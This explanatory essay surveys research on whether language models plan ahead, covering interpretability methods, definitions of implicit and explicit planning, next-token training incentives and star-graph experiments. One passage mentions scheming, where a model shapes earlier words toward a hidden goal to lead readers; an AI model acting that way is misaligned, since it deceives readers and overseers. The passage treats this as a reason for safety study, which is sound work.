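# Implicit and explicit planning in language models: storing information for later and shaping present output to fit what is to come

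## What can a model prepare before it writes the next word?

A language model plans when it prepares for later words while producing the current one. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continue a text piece by piece. This procedure does not require them to draft a sentence in advance, and a model could choose each word only when it reaches that point in the text. Researchers have nonetheless found information about later words inside models before those words appear, though they disagree about how much of it counts as planning.

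The essay *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* distinguishes implicit from explicit planning. Implicit planning is like noticing where the stairs are as you enter an unfamiliar building, which may help later but doesn't change how you walk in. Explicit planning is like wanting to end a birthday verse on "cake" and choosing the start of the line to lead there. A model can do either without writing out a plan in its output, so most of the evidence comes from the numbers inside the network.

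### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model assigns the token at each position a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector one layer at a time. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Gemma-3-4B, the small Google model that *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) examines, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Its whole computation can be laid out as a grid with a column for every token and a row for every layer.

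The activations in one column make up the residual stream at that position. Each layer adds its result to the vector that it receives instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the update has three terms, which in words come to this:

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the multilayer perceptron adds

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so layer 20 can still use a result from layer 6.

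The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a position's "query" vector with the "key" vector of every position it may draw on, and gives closer matches more weight. It then adds the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors to the stream at the position that supplied the query. A causal mask limits the sources to that position and earlier ones, so information never moves to an earlier position or a lower layer.

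At the top of each position's column, an unembedding step compares the final vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token and converts the resulting scores, or logits, into probabilities for the next token. When the model generates text, the software uses only the last position's probabilities to pick a token, then appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

### A training target one token away

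Training uses existing text. At each position, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the actual next token and computes the loss as its negative logarithm. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The program adds up the losses over all positions and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that the loss at each step depends only on the immediate prediction, which makes it unclear why a model would prepare for anything later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides an example. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the target at the position of "Texas" is the word "is", which a model can predict without knowing which city is the capital. An activation that already carried "Austin" at that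 point would not reduce the loss there, and it would take up capacity that the present prediction might have used. But training minimizes the loss summed over all positions, so it also adjusts earlier computations that a later prediction draws on.

### One pass, two effects

A forward pass is one run of the computation from the bottom layer to the top. At each position, it produces a prediction of the next token and a set of activations, one per layer, that later positions can read through attention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on the fact that a small change to one activation shifts the final vector at its own position and at every later position.

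An experiment by Zahedi and colleagues shows the second effect. They gave Gemma five solved country-and-capital examples, followed by "Q: Russia", a line break and "A:". The token after "Russia" is a line break, so the prediction at that position has nothing to do with capitals. They replaced the activation at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. At any layer up to 21, this changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it did not change the answer, because the information had already passed to later positions. The experiment shows that information passes from one position to another, which any model would need to answer the question, but not that the model prepared anything in advance.

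A model's activations at each position are determined by its weights and the text up to that point. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing them, so rerunning the model on the longer text reproduces them exactly. In practice, software often stores parts of them to avoid repeating the computation. If the activations at the end of one line of verse contain a rhyme for the next line, that information can simply be stored for later positions to use, or it can also change the words the model outputs before the rhyme.

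### Instruments for reading activations

The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding step to an activation from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. The same operation works on any direction in activation space. The direction promotes the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the highest dot products with it. For prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Zahedi and colleagues found that the logit lens at the last position shows the state from about layer 25 of Gemma, and the capital in later layers.

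The logit lens shows what the model is about to output at a given position, so it can miss information stored for later. At the word "Dallas", for example, the model is not about to output "Texas", and over 25 such questions the lens typically showed the state there only from layer 22. The Jacobian lens, a refinement by Gurnee and colleagues, estimates how an activation affects both the present output and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. With it, the state was among the top five words at the city's position from about layer 7.

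A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a prompt and could predict, among other things, the length of the coming response. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, but a more complex one may learn to compute the property itself, in which case its success reflects the probe as much as the model. As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones.

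Probes can find only what the researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and the total size of the entries, so the autoencoder learns to represent each activation with few nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction, and if that direction stands for one recognisable concept, researchers call it a feature. For example, the activation at the end of "Golden Gate Bridge" might be broken into a feature for the bridge and a few others for cities or place names.

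A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse list to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe a state. Hanna and Ameisen find that when Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, is given "Someone who handles financial records is", transcoder features for accounting are active before the model writes "an accountant".

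### Instruments for changing them

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, as in the experiment with Russia and Japan. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris". A researcher reruns the first prompt with one activation swapped in from the second. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. A full experiment repeats this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, and measures how much some score changes, such as the difference between the two answers' logits.

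Ablation removes part of a model's computation, commonly by setting a feature to zero. If an "Austin" feature is active at the word "Texas", and setting it to zero stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, then the later output depended on that feature. The model would probably still write "is" in between.

Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations while the model runs. Zahedi and colleagues replace an activation h with h + α‖h‖d, where ‖h‖ is the length of h, d is a direction of length one and α is a chosen strength. After a prompt that ends "Q: France" and "A:", adding the logit-lens direction for "Tokyo" at the last position makes the model answer "Tokyo". Across four kinds of question, this steering succeeded for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward.

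Their comparison of directions covers both effects of a forward pass, setting the output at the current position and changing what later positions read. At the layers where the logit-lens direction worked best for setting the output, the Jacobian-lens direction for the same word succeeded on at most 7% of items. The Jacobian-lens direction worked better for changing what later positions read. When the researchers exchanged one country for another at the country's own position, it produced the new capital in 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for the logit-lens direction. At layer 8 the two directions for a word were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.06. In this model, the direction that makes a position output a word is therefore largely separate from the one that passes the word on. The result is limited because both kinds of exchange failed almost entirely on antonyms and translations,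 although patching in the whole activation succeeded there in 80 to 88% of cases.

A feature circuit joins many such pieces into a graph whose nodes are input tokens, features and output logits. Each edge shows how much one node directly raises or lowers another. In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit for the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote "an", which raise the logit of "an". The edge values are exact only when the attention patterns and the scaling factors inside the layers are held fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the positions it did.

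### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders can show that information is present in an activation, but not whether the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

In the Dallas question, "Texas" is readable in Gemma at the word "Dallas" and again at the last position, just before the answer. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state with another at each position separately. At the city's position, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, about as often as when the whole activation was patched in. At the last position, it did so in at most 8%, and on the Dallas question it answered "California" rather than its capital, "Sacramento". The capital comes from the copy of "Texas" at the city's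 position, but a chart of lens readings would show no difference between the two copies. The test covers one small model and only questions that it answers correctly, but one clear case is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from it.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that cover the objects flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction, so probes alone would have pointed to the wrong layer.

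Intervention results also need careful interpretation. An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the model wasn't using the information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A large enough edit can disturb the output whatever its direction, so Zahedi and colleagues compared their edits, which swapped one country for another, with random edits of the same size. The random edits almost never produced the new answer. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while patching can test whether it is sufficient. A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

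## How does storing information differ from letting the future shape the present word?

In *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, Nicky Pochinkov distinguishes implicit planning, in which a model stores information for later, from explicit planning, in which the model shapes its present output to fit what is to come. An intervention can show that a model uses information later without showing that the information affected any word in between. The post probably dates from mid-April 2026, since Pochinkov wrote it on day 15 of Inkhaven, a month-long daily blogging residency, and Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026* (2026) reports that the residency's second round ran through that month.

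The post's example of implicit planning is a model that recognises a topic and recalls templates it could follow. A recalled template also affects the output eventually, but that alone doesn't make the planning explicit. Suppose a model reads the title of a cake recipe and recalls that recipes list the ingredients before the method. When it then writes "Ingredients", the template has supplied the word only because that heading belongs at this point. If the model adds extra sugar to the list because it expects the method to end with a caramel topping, a later step has changed the present words and the planning is explicit.

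The second half of the post instead contrasts inferring from earlier observations with reasoning back from a future goal. Taken literally, this contrast doesn't fit a language model, because the causal mask keeps later tokens out of the computation and the model has to infer any goal from earlier text. Researchers can test whether a representation of that goal changes the words that lead up to it.

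The words alone may not reveal whether a future goal shaped them. Pochinkov imagines two robots that each go a mile north every day, one with the goal of reaching the north pole and the other without it. Their tracks would look identical. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the destination inside the first robot and see whether it turned.

### Other ways in which plans differ

Pochinkov's post compares plans along six other axes. For a model writing a wedding speech, the time horizon is how far ahead it represents the text, which could be the next phrase or the whole speech. Its plan may be vague (something warm about the couple) or specific (a story about a missed train). The option space is the range of endings it keeps open. Forward dependency is how much parts of the plan constrain one another, as when the story works only if the speech has already mentioned the bride's poor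 sense of direction. Consistency is the extent to which the model sticks to one decision rather than deciding again at each step. Finally, the plan may be external, as a written outline, or internal, in the activations.

None of these axes determines whether planning is implicit or explicit. For example, a recalled template may cover a whole essay and still be implicit, while a model that picks "an" because it expects "accountant" is planning explicitly, even though it looks only two tokens ahead. The post does loosely tie explicit planning to forward dependency, on the grounds that working back from a goal usually involves more constraints.

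A model may plan the gist of a text further ahead than its details, so a single figure for how far ahead it plans can mislead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined how much information about the final answer is present in models' activations while they write out their reasoning. Early on, the activations sometimes carried a rough signal of the answer, particularly in tasks that depend on meaning. In tasks that need several exact steps, such as working out parity (whether a count is odd or even), the early signal was close to random. Even where a rough signal existed, it was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when asked to reply without reasoning.

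### "Austin" and "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen turn the distinction into two conditions on a model's internal representation of a later word or concept. The model plans forward if the representation causes it to produce that word somewhere after the next token. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write a context in which the word fits. They use the term latent planning only when both conditions hold.

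In "The capital of Texas is Austin", k is 2 at the word "Texas". If an "Austin" feature is active there and the later answer depends on it, the feature meets the first condition. It fails the second, because the model would probably write "is" without it.

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the article's form depends on the sound that follows, so we write "an accountant" but "a bookkeeper". To choose the article reliably, a model needs some information about the word after it. If a representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an", the later word has shaped the earlier one, and the planning is backward as well as forward.

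A correct article doesn't prove that this happened. A model with no noun prepared could write "a", the more common article, and then choose "bookkeeper" to match. It could also have learned that "an" tends to follow this phrase, without representing any noun. The definition therefore refers to a representation and its effects as well as the finished sentence.

The two cases differ more in their sentences than in what the model stores. After "Someone from the capital of Texas is", the same "Austin" would affect the very next word, since a person from Austin is "an Austinite" and a person from Boston is "a Bostonian". Whether a feature is implicit or explicit therefore depends on which output word is being considered, and one feature may have no influence on the next word but a strong influence on the word after that.

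### Two definitions of forward and backward planning

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, define the same two terms more loosely. Forward planning means creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later "goal" word. Backward planning means using those representations when producing the words before the goal word. They apply the stricter requirements only to what they call successful planning, in which the early representation must help cause the goal word and the words in between must make the goal word more likely.

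When a researcher steers a model from one rhyme to another, the middle of the line may change but suit the new rhyme no better than the old middle did. Under the looser definition, the model has planned backward unsuccessfully, but under Hanna and Ameisen's definition it has not planned backward, because the new context does not license the new word. Hanna and Ameisen found roughly this pattern when Qwen-3 models completed couplets.

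The looser definition separates an attempt to plan from its result, which is useful for studying small models that may use a plan badly. But an intervention can disturb the middle of a line for many reasons. The stricter definition excludes changes unrelated to reaching the goal, as a definition of explicit planning must.

### Rival vocabularies

"Implicit" and "explicit" have a second meaning in much of this literature. Maar and colleagues call planning implicit if the plan is in the model's activations and explicit if it is in the output. Hanna and Ameisen likewise use "explicit" for plans that a model puts into words, as in a chain of thought. In this sense, a model that chooses "an" because of "accountant" plans implicitly, since it never writes the plan down. Pochinkov's post treats the location of the plan as a separate question. Calling a plan in the output a "written plan" avoids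 confusing the two meanings.

Wu and colleagues use different terms to distinguish two reasons why an activation might hold something useful for later. In pre-caching, the model computes features that help later predictions even if they are irrelevant to the present one. With breadcrumbs, the features that are most useful for the present prediction also happen to help later ones.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, contrast planning with improvisation, in which the model chooses a word only when it reaches that word's position. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish between "planning-compatible representations", from which a probe can read a later word much better than it can from other positions, and "causally active planning sites", where swapping in an activation from another run redirects the later word.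 *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses "planning" most broadly, measuring it by how much information the model's computation on the text so far carries about its later choices.

These vocabularies classify the two example sentences differently:

| Vocabulary | Source | "Austin", active at "Texas" | "Accountant", which decides "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit or explicit, by effect on the present word | *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* | Implicit | Explicit |
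| Implicit or explicit, by where the plan is | Maar and colleagues | Implicit | Implicit |
| Latent planning | Hanna and Ameisen | No, only forward planning | Yes |
| Pre-caching or breadcrumbs | Wu and colleagues | Pre-caching | Breadcrumbs |
| Planning or improvisation | Nainani and colleagues | Neither | Not planning, on a literal reading |
| Planning-compatible representation or causally active site | Ma and Rui | Causally active, if a swap changes the city | Causally active, if a swap changes the noun |
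| Information about later choices | *Internal Planning in Language Models* | Counts as planning | Counts as planning |

The row for pre-caching and breadcrumbs is the most likely to confuse readers. Pre-caching is storage by definition, so it belongs with implicit planning. Yet Pochinkov's post treats it as the more explicit option and breadcrumbs as "implicit happenstance". This distinction seems to be based on purpose. Wu and colleagues say a model pre-caches "deliberately" and leaves breadcrumbs "unintentionally", putting both words in quotation marks. Pochinkov also stresses that pre-cached information takes up room that the present prediction could have used.

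Planning is explicit, in the post's sense, when a model chooses the present word to suit a later one. Storing information specifically for later use is different, even though the capacity it takes may make the model predict the present word slightly worse.

In the "accountant" example, a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" helps the model predict "an" immediately and then helps it predict the noun. Because it helps with both the present and a later prediction, it is a breadcrumb. This standard example of explicit planning is therefore a case of what Wu and colleagues call unintentional, the opposite of what Pochinkov's reading would suggest. Many breadcrumbs, however, involve no explicit planning. A model that recognises a text as French can use this for every word it predicts, without any particular later word influencing the present one.

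A measure of pre-caching therefore does not measure explicit planning. A model might do no pre-caching and still choose "an" because of the upcoming word "accountant", since getting the article right reduces the loss at the article's position.

Nainani and colleagues define planning and improvisation in a way that leaves out storage. They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a later word and subtracting it removes that word from the output. The subtraction must also change the next token and at least one token between the next token and the later word. Subtracting the "Austin" feature at "Texas" leaves "is" unchanged, so the model isn't planning. It isn't improvising either, because an improvising feature has its effect only at the last step before the word. In the "accountant" case, no token stands between "an" and "accountant", so one of the changes required for planning cannot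 occur. Nainani and colleagues don't present their definitions as complete, and the definitions suit longer plans better than a neighbouring article and noun.

### A dichotomy, a scale or two stages?

For one representation and one output word, the distinction looks binary. The model either would or would not have written the same word had it expected a different continuation. The answer for the Texas sentence is the opposite of the answer for the accountant sentence.

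Models produce probabilities, however, and these can shift by any amount. A representation of "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" from 40% to 45%, or from 40% to 95%. Over a whole line, a planned word might affect one word or nearly all of them. Pochinkov describes explicitness in degrees, and says the plans in one earlier study of paragraphs have a medium amount of it. This suits a comparison of whole passages, but it can hide a difference in kind, because a model that stores a very detailed ending without adjusting any words to fit it is not planning explicitly to any degree.

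Maar and colleagues treat forward and backward planning as two parts of one mechanism. In forward planning, the model represents the goal, and in backward planning, it conditions the words in between on that goal. This explains how a model could have one part without the other, which would be hard to explain if planning were a single scale. Hanna and Ameisen's results fit this account, because both abilities improved as the Qwen-3 models grew, but forward planning improved earlier. The results suggest that backward planning is harder to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn what each kind of context requires for it. For example, the circuit that links a noun to its article doesn't help prepare a rhyme.

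But storing information doesn't always lead to shaping the present word, because much of what a model stores is not a goal it could work back from. The name of a character, the language of the text or the layout of a recipe may help the model predict hundreds of later words without indicating any particular one. Implicit planning is therefore broader than forward planning, which concerns a specific word or concept.

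Shaping does not always depend on storage either. The representation of "accountant" that forms at "is" can determine the article within the same forward pass. At the next position, the model could compute the noun again from the text, which now includes "an". In that case, the early representation would affect the noun only through its effect on the article. Storing and shaping are better understood as two effects a representation can have, each strong or weak, and neither guarantees the other.

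### Whether storage deserves the name

In everyday speech, preparation often counts as planning. Someone who packs an umbrella has planned for rain, even if they walk to work by the usual route. Wu and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe larger models that pre-cache as "planning for the future". They argue that when a model uses part of its limited computation on something that doesn't help the present prediction, the later benefit explains why. Breadcrumbs don't need this explanation because their present benefit is enough to account for them.

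Hanna and Ameisen object that planning means reasoning about which actions will reach a goal, and in what order. They argue that most earlier studies looked inside models for a goal but not for reasoning towards it. They call their definition "stringent" in the abstract of *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier version of their paper. A looser definition would cover almost everything a language model does, because attention lets later positions use what earlier ones computed.

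Counting whatever a probe can find also has a practical problem, because a probe can find information that later steps don't use. Ma and Rui studied models from three families as they completed couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that copy. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B continued to rely on the word at the end of the first line, and changing the activation at the line break had almost no effect on their rhymes. Ma and Rui point out that a line break which attends to the rhyming word may pick up its sound without any later step reading it from there. In that case, the information is present at the line break, but the model hasn't used it to prepare anything.

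Storing information is more reasonably called planning when the model uses the information later and it did not help with the word being written at the time. "Austin" in the Texas sentence may meet this standard, but an unused rhyme at a line break does not. Some purposes still require the stricter sense of planning, in which what is to come shapes the present word. Hanna and Ameisen are interested in planning partly because of scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. A model that fits its earlier words to a hidden conclusion may be leading the reader towards it, which isn't true of a model that represents its answer early but writes the same words it would have written anyway.

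The choice of definition also affects how common planning appears to be. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models, the smallest with one billion parameters, and call implicit planning, as they define it, a universal mechanism. Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal, because Gemma-2-2B completed a couplet by improvising. Hanna and Ameisen find that even Qwen-3 14B seldom plans several tokens ahead. These studies also used different models and tests, so the definitions account for only part of the disagreement.

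## Why would next-token training produce either kind?

Both kinds of planning can lower the next-token loss, but at different positions. Preparing "Austin" at the word "Texas" helps the model later, when it has to predict the city. Anticipating "accountant" before writing the article helps immediately, because it makes "an" easier to predict. Training could therefore produce explicit planning even without any pressure to store information for later.

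### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Attention carries information forward through the text, and the gradient follows the same paths backwards. Wu and colleagues separate these paths by supposing, for the moment, that every position has its own copy of the weights. If θᵢ is the copy at position i and ℓᵢ is the average loss there, the total loss is

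ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + … + ℓₙ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

The second term contains θ₁ because position 2 can attend to what the model computed at position 1. The first term does not contain θ₂, because the causal mask stops information from moving backwards. In a real model all the copies are one set of weights, so the gradient adds up the contributions from every copy:

∇ℓ = the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j

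Terms with i = j improve a prediction by changing the computation at the same position, while terms with i < j change an earlier computation to reduce a later loss. Wu and colleagues call the i < j terms off-diagonal, and these create the pressure to store information. In the Texas sentence, one of them measures how the loss on "Austin" would change if the model computed something different at "Texas". If computing the city at "Texas" helps the later prediction, this term pushes the weights towards doing so.

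*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) argues that a model will predict the next token less accurately if this improves its predictions over the whole text, and will do most of its preparing for later tokens where the next token is easy to predict. Caspar Oesterheld's comment on the post gives a simple example, in which one network summarises an input and two smaller networks use the summary to predict a first and a second item. If the summary has limited room, the best summary may make the first prediction slightly worse and the second much better. This trade-off would disappear if the summary had unlimited room.

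### Removing the pressure

Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but their losses no longer affect how the model computes those activations. This should give the model the best weights for predicting the next token at each position, given the activations from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such weights under conditions that include a strongly convex loss, which real networks do not have.

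The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. A small gap, like the one Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-2, means that a model can do nearly as well on breadcrumbs alone, but ordinary models may still pre-cache a lot. If preparing for later text adds 0.01 to the loss on present predictions and takes 0.03 off the loss on later ones, the gap is 0.02. The gap is also 0.02 if preparing adds 0.30 and takes off 0.32, even though the added loss on present predictions is thirty times as large.

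Wu and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the local myopia bonus, for a particular trained model. They keep the activations the model stored at earlier positions and train a second set of weights to use them for the present prediction alone. The bonus is how much this lowers the loss. If it is close to zero, preparing for later positions did little to worsen the original model's present predictions.

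### Features learned at other positions

A model may also compute something useless for its next prediction because the computation was useful elsewhere. To account for this, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient into three parts that add up exactly to the whole. For an activation at a chosen layer and position, the direct part passes through that activation to the prediction of the next token, and the pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions. The shared part does not pass through the activation but still changes the weights that compute it, since the model uses the same weights at every position. To separate the parts, they compute the gradient again while treating the activation as a constant, and compare the result with the ordinary gradient.

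They call the effect of the shared part "circuit sharing". For example, in "She moved to the Texas capital, Austin", a model has to predict the city soon after reading "Texas capital". Weights that learn to recall the city there will also run at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". They may produce "Austin" there even if the loss on later tokens never trained them to do so in sentences of this form.

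Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing, so finding "Austin" at "Texas" in a myopic model would not prove the breadcrumbs hypothesis's suggestion that "Austin" helped to predict "is". To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues gave a model one set of weights for the positions before a chosen point and another for those after it. Circuit sharing can explain a feature only if some position uses it for its own prediction. An intermediate result that helps only when another position uses it can develop only through pre-caching. In a toy task that depended on such a result, Rofin and colleagues' myopic models failed to learn the solution.

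### Anticipating a noun to predict its article

The pressure towards explicit planning can come entirely from the present loss. Suppose that after "Someone who handles financial records is", the text continues with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "an auditor" 10% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 20% of the time. The probability of the next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it:

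P("an") = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

P("a") = 0.2

Suppose the nouns likely to come next make "an" the correct article 80% of the time. A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.50 nats on the article. If it ignored the coming noun and gave "an" a probability of only 0.2, because "a" is more common overall, its average loss would be about 1.33 nats. Training to reduce the loss on the article therefore favors taking the noun into account before writing it.

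The model can predict the article without listing the possible nouns and adding up their probabilities. After a common phrase, the frequency of "an" in the training data would be enough. That frequency would not help with a description that was not in the training data, such as an unusual way of describing an optometrist. But the model already has to connect descriptions with professions to predict the nouns themselves, and it can use the same connections to predict the article.

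A myopic model could learn to do this too. The loss on the article and the computation that anticipates the noun both occur at the position of "is", so the relevant gradient term has i = j and myopic training keeps it. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. It implies that the myopia gap measures the value of preparing at one position for predictions at another, not how much an expected word shapes the present one.

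Explicit planning may contribute to the gap over longer stretches of text. If a whole line of verse has to lead to "rabbit", a myopic model must work out the rhyme again at each word or rely on whatever information happens to remain from earlier words. An ordinary model can choose the rhyme at the line break and store it for use throughout the line. Removing the off-diagonal terms might therefore make the line fit its ending less well, and some of the resulting loss would come from poorer explicit planning.

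Next-token training does not encourage a model to write text that makes its later predictions easier, because the training text already exists and the model's prediction cannot change what comes next. The post by janus calls this property consequence-blindness. In the example above, writing "a" would make the noun easier to predict, since "bookkeeper" is then certain, whereas two nouns remain possible after "an". The model still learns to write "an" here because people usually do, and people often have the noun in mind when they choose the article.

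### Teacher forcing and the star graph

Training may not teach a model to anticipate later text, even when there is an incentive to do so. During training, the model sees the correct text up to each position, even where its own prediction would have been wrong. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that this method, called teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

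Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned that a model may never learn to predict some tokens well. This differs from the more familiar worry that errors build up while a model generates text. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is over 86%, but that calculation assumes the model has learned to predict each token well and then makes errors during generation.

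The test uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one starting node. For example, one path might run 7, 2, 9, 4 and another 7, 5, 1, 8. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (4), and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step involves a choice. To pick 2 instead of 5, the model can work back from 4 to 9 and from 9 to 2. This is explicit planning, since the node it picks must lead to the later ones.

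Under teacher forcing, the model has an easier way to predict every node after the first. When it has to predict 9, it can already see the correct 2 before it, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the loss on the first node can train it to work backwards. To predict that node correctly, the model must get every step of the backward search right. If it had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and the model would get no credit for a partly correct one.

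Transformers and models using Mamba, a different architecture, all failed in this way. They fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking one of the paths at random. Given a wrong first node, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many paths. Training on reversed paths, which start at the goal, solved the problem. Hiding the correct answer from the input during training also solved it, but only on some of the easier graphs.

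This difficulty need not affect the accountant sentence. Seeing "an" rules out "bookkeeper" but does not determine "accountant", so training on the noun still teaches the model to connect the description with the profession. Circuit sharing could then make that connection available at "is" as well. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that similar trouble affects some ordinary writing. A novel may describe a conflict before the backstory that explains it, and a model might learn to resolve conflicts from the text it has seen without learning how to set them up.

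### How general is the failure?

Later work supports the result on the original task but not the broader claim that next-token training cannot teach this kind of planning. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that small transformers failed on graphs of only nine nodes even after training on 100 million examples. They succeeded on small graphs when random tokens in the correct answer were missing or replaced during training, although they were still trained to predict the next token. A missing node stops the model from looking up the next link and also creates easier versions of the task. If the model has to predict 9 without seeing 2, it needs to work back only one step from 4. Frydenlund argues that these easier versions matter more than blocking the lookup shortcut, although his methods also worked less well as the graphs grew.

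In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to give only the first node of the answer. This made the cheat impossible, but the models still had to learn the whole backward search without partial credit. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look ahead up to three steps and failed abruptly at four. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven with its written reasoning turned off.

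This limit is more about what training can discover than what a transformer can compute. GPT-4o failed to learn when trained directly on problems longer than five steps, but after training on five-step problems it did better than chance on problems of up to eight. In an earlier experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, small transformers learned to look ahead at least 15 steps when trained on both short and long problems. The star graph deliberately leaves out easy cases, but ordinary text contains dependencies of many lengths, so it may let models build up from easy cases in a similar way.

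Another solution is to change the training text and keep the training method. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later part of the path into the training data before the path itself. Models trained this way solved some longer star graphs after generating their own subgoal of this kind. The subgoal is a plan written in the output, so the model does not need to hold the same plan in its activations to succeed.

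### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the loss by making the model predict the next k tokens from each position, usually through extra output layers, called heads, on top of a shared network. Training minimises the average loss over all the heads. With k = 2, the model must predict both "is" and "Austin" at the word "Texas". Computing "Austin" there reduces the loss at that position, even if no later position uses the result. The best prediction for the next word stays the same, but the extra task may help the model learn how that word depends on later ones.

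In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to predict different numbers of extra tokens. All the models generated text one token at a time. On star graphs with two paths, with half a million examples, training to predict one extra token raised accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. The extra head has to predict the second node without seeing the first, so it cannot use the Clever Hans cheat.

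Huang and colleagues then used a binary tree, where the path branches at every step and the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary models now improved with more data, but those with multi-token training still did better in most settings. The benefit varied widely on other tasks. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a set of true-or-false values must satisfy many conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with k = 7. On Countdown, where the model must find a calculation that reaches a target number, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

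A mathematical analysis of a two-layer transformer suggests why the extra loss helps. Training the extra head to predict the end of a short path teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads to it. With the ordinary loss, both layers have to become useful together before either gets a clear training signal. An eight-layer model trained on larger star graphs showed the same backward pattern of attention. It works out the first step by starting from the end, although it still writes the path forwards.

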